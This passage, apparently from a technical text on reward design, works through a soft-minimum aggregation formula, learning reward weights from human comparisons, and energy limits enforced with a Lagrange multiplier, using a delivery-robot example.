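(w₁q₁e^(αq₁) + w₂q₂e^(αq₂) + …) / (w₁e^(αq₁) + w₂e^(αq₂) + …)

At α = 0 this is an ordinary weighted average. A negative α gives more weight to the worst component. With equal weights, α = −5 and qualities of 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.33 instead of 0.6. Raising the lower quality to 0.4 increases the result to 0.44. Raising the higher quality from 0.9 to 1 slightly lowers the result, from 0.328 to 0.321, because the better component then counts for less. A weighted sum with positive weights never falls when a component improves.

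### Learning the weights from comparisons

A designer can avoid stating a weight by letting people compare examples of behaviour. If the delivery robot's owner prefers C to both B and D, those two comparisons are enough to select C. They are consistent with any exchange rate between 2 and 6.7 parcels per kWh, so they may not be enough if a new policy becomes available.

Scale still affects how such a method learns. Suppose it starts with all values of w equally likely. With energy in kilowatt-hours, the two answers leave w between 0.13 and 0.33, a fifth of the range. In watt-hours, they leave only 0.993 to 0.998, half a percent of the range, and a method that samples candidate weights could easily miss it. MORAL, the method of Peschl and colleagues, avoids this by dividing each reward by the return of a policy that imitates an expert. If one expert maximized parcels and another minimized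 energy, the scales would be 100 parcels and 2 kWh, and the two answers would leave 8% of the range whatever the energy unit.

Muslimani and colleagues learn weights by making the alignment score itself the target of training. They minimize

1 − average of y·tanh(G₁ − G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two examples, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh never goes beyond −1 or 1, so a few mistaken answers cannot dominate the result. However, it is almost flat when returns differ by much more than 1, so designers still have to keep the returns on a suitable scale. For *Gran Turismo 7*, experts ranked videos of 79 races from most aggressive to most timid, and the method learned the weights on collisions and gaining ground. The resulting cars had more distinct driving styles than those trained with the usual Bradley–Terry method.

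People can only compare what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 for simple tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.26 for humanoids. Videos do not show how hard a robot presses on someone's arm. Rare events are also missing from most examples. If a car crashes once in 100,000 km, a few hundred short clips will probably contain no crash, in which case people's answers cannot help set the weight on crashing.

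### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Designers can also set a limit, such as an average of 7 kWh a day for the delivery robot. A common way to meet it is to maximize parcels − λ × kWh and adjust λ, called the multiplier, during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (energy used − limit))

The multiplier λ is an exchange rate in parcels per kWh. When the robot exceeds its energy limit, λ rises by the excess times a step size, η. With η = 0.5 and λ starting at zero, the robot first learns D, which exceeds the limit by 5 kWh. This raises λ to 2.5, the robot switches to C, and λ stays at 2.5. If energy were measured in watt-hours, the designer would write the limit as 7,000 and adjust η, and the robot would still settle on C. Adding the turbo mode would not change this either.

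A limit that falls between the energy use of two policies is harder to meet. With a limit of 9 kWh and η = 0.3, λ eventually cycles through 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 2.4 and 1.8, for which the best policies are C, C, D, C and D. The average over the cycle is exactly 9 kWh and 94 parcels, but the robot never settles on a policy that uses 9 kWh. The final policy is C or D, depending on when training stops. If the robot may randomize, it can follow C on 60% of days and D on 40%. Otherwise, C is the best policy within the limit.

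The final multiplier is also a useful check on the limit. At a limit of 9 kWh it is about 2, so the last kilowatt-hour allowed brings only about two more parcels. An owner who would rather save that energy can lower the limit. Just below 7 kWh the multiplier jumps to 6.7, because a tighter limit means replacing some days of C with B.

Limits work best when something outside the designer's judgment sets them, such as a battery's capacity or a safety regulation. Otherwise, the designer still has to guess a number, although a limit of 7 kWh is easier to discuss than a weight of 0.2. A limit also gives no credit for staying well below it. If the limit is 15 kWh, λ falls to zero and energy use no longer counts in the objective. If the limit is 1.5 kWh, no policy can meet it and λ grows without bound. A limit on the average also permits very bad days as long as good ones balance them, which may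 be acceptable for energy but not for collisions.

Degrave and colleagues handled hard limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, by ending the simulation and giving the agent a large negative reward when it crossed one. This penalty applies to each run that crosses a limit rather than to an average over runs, but designers still have to choose its size.
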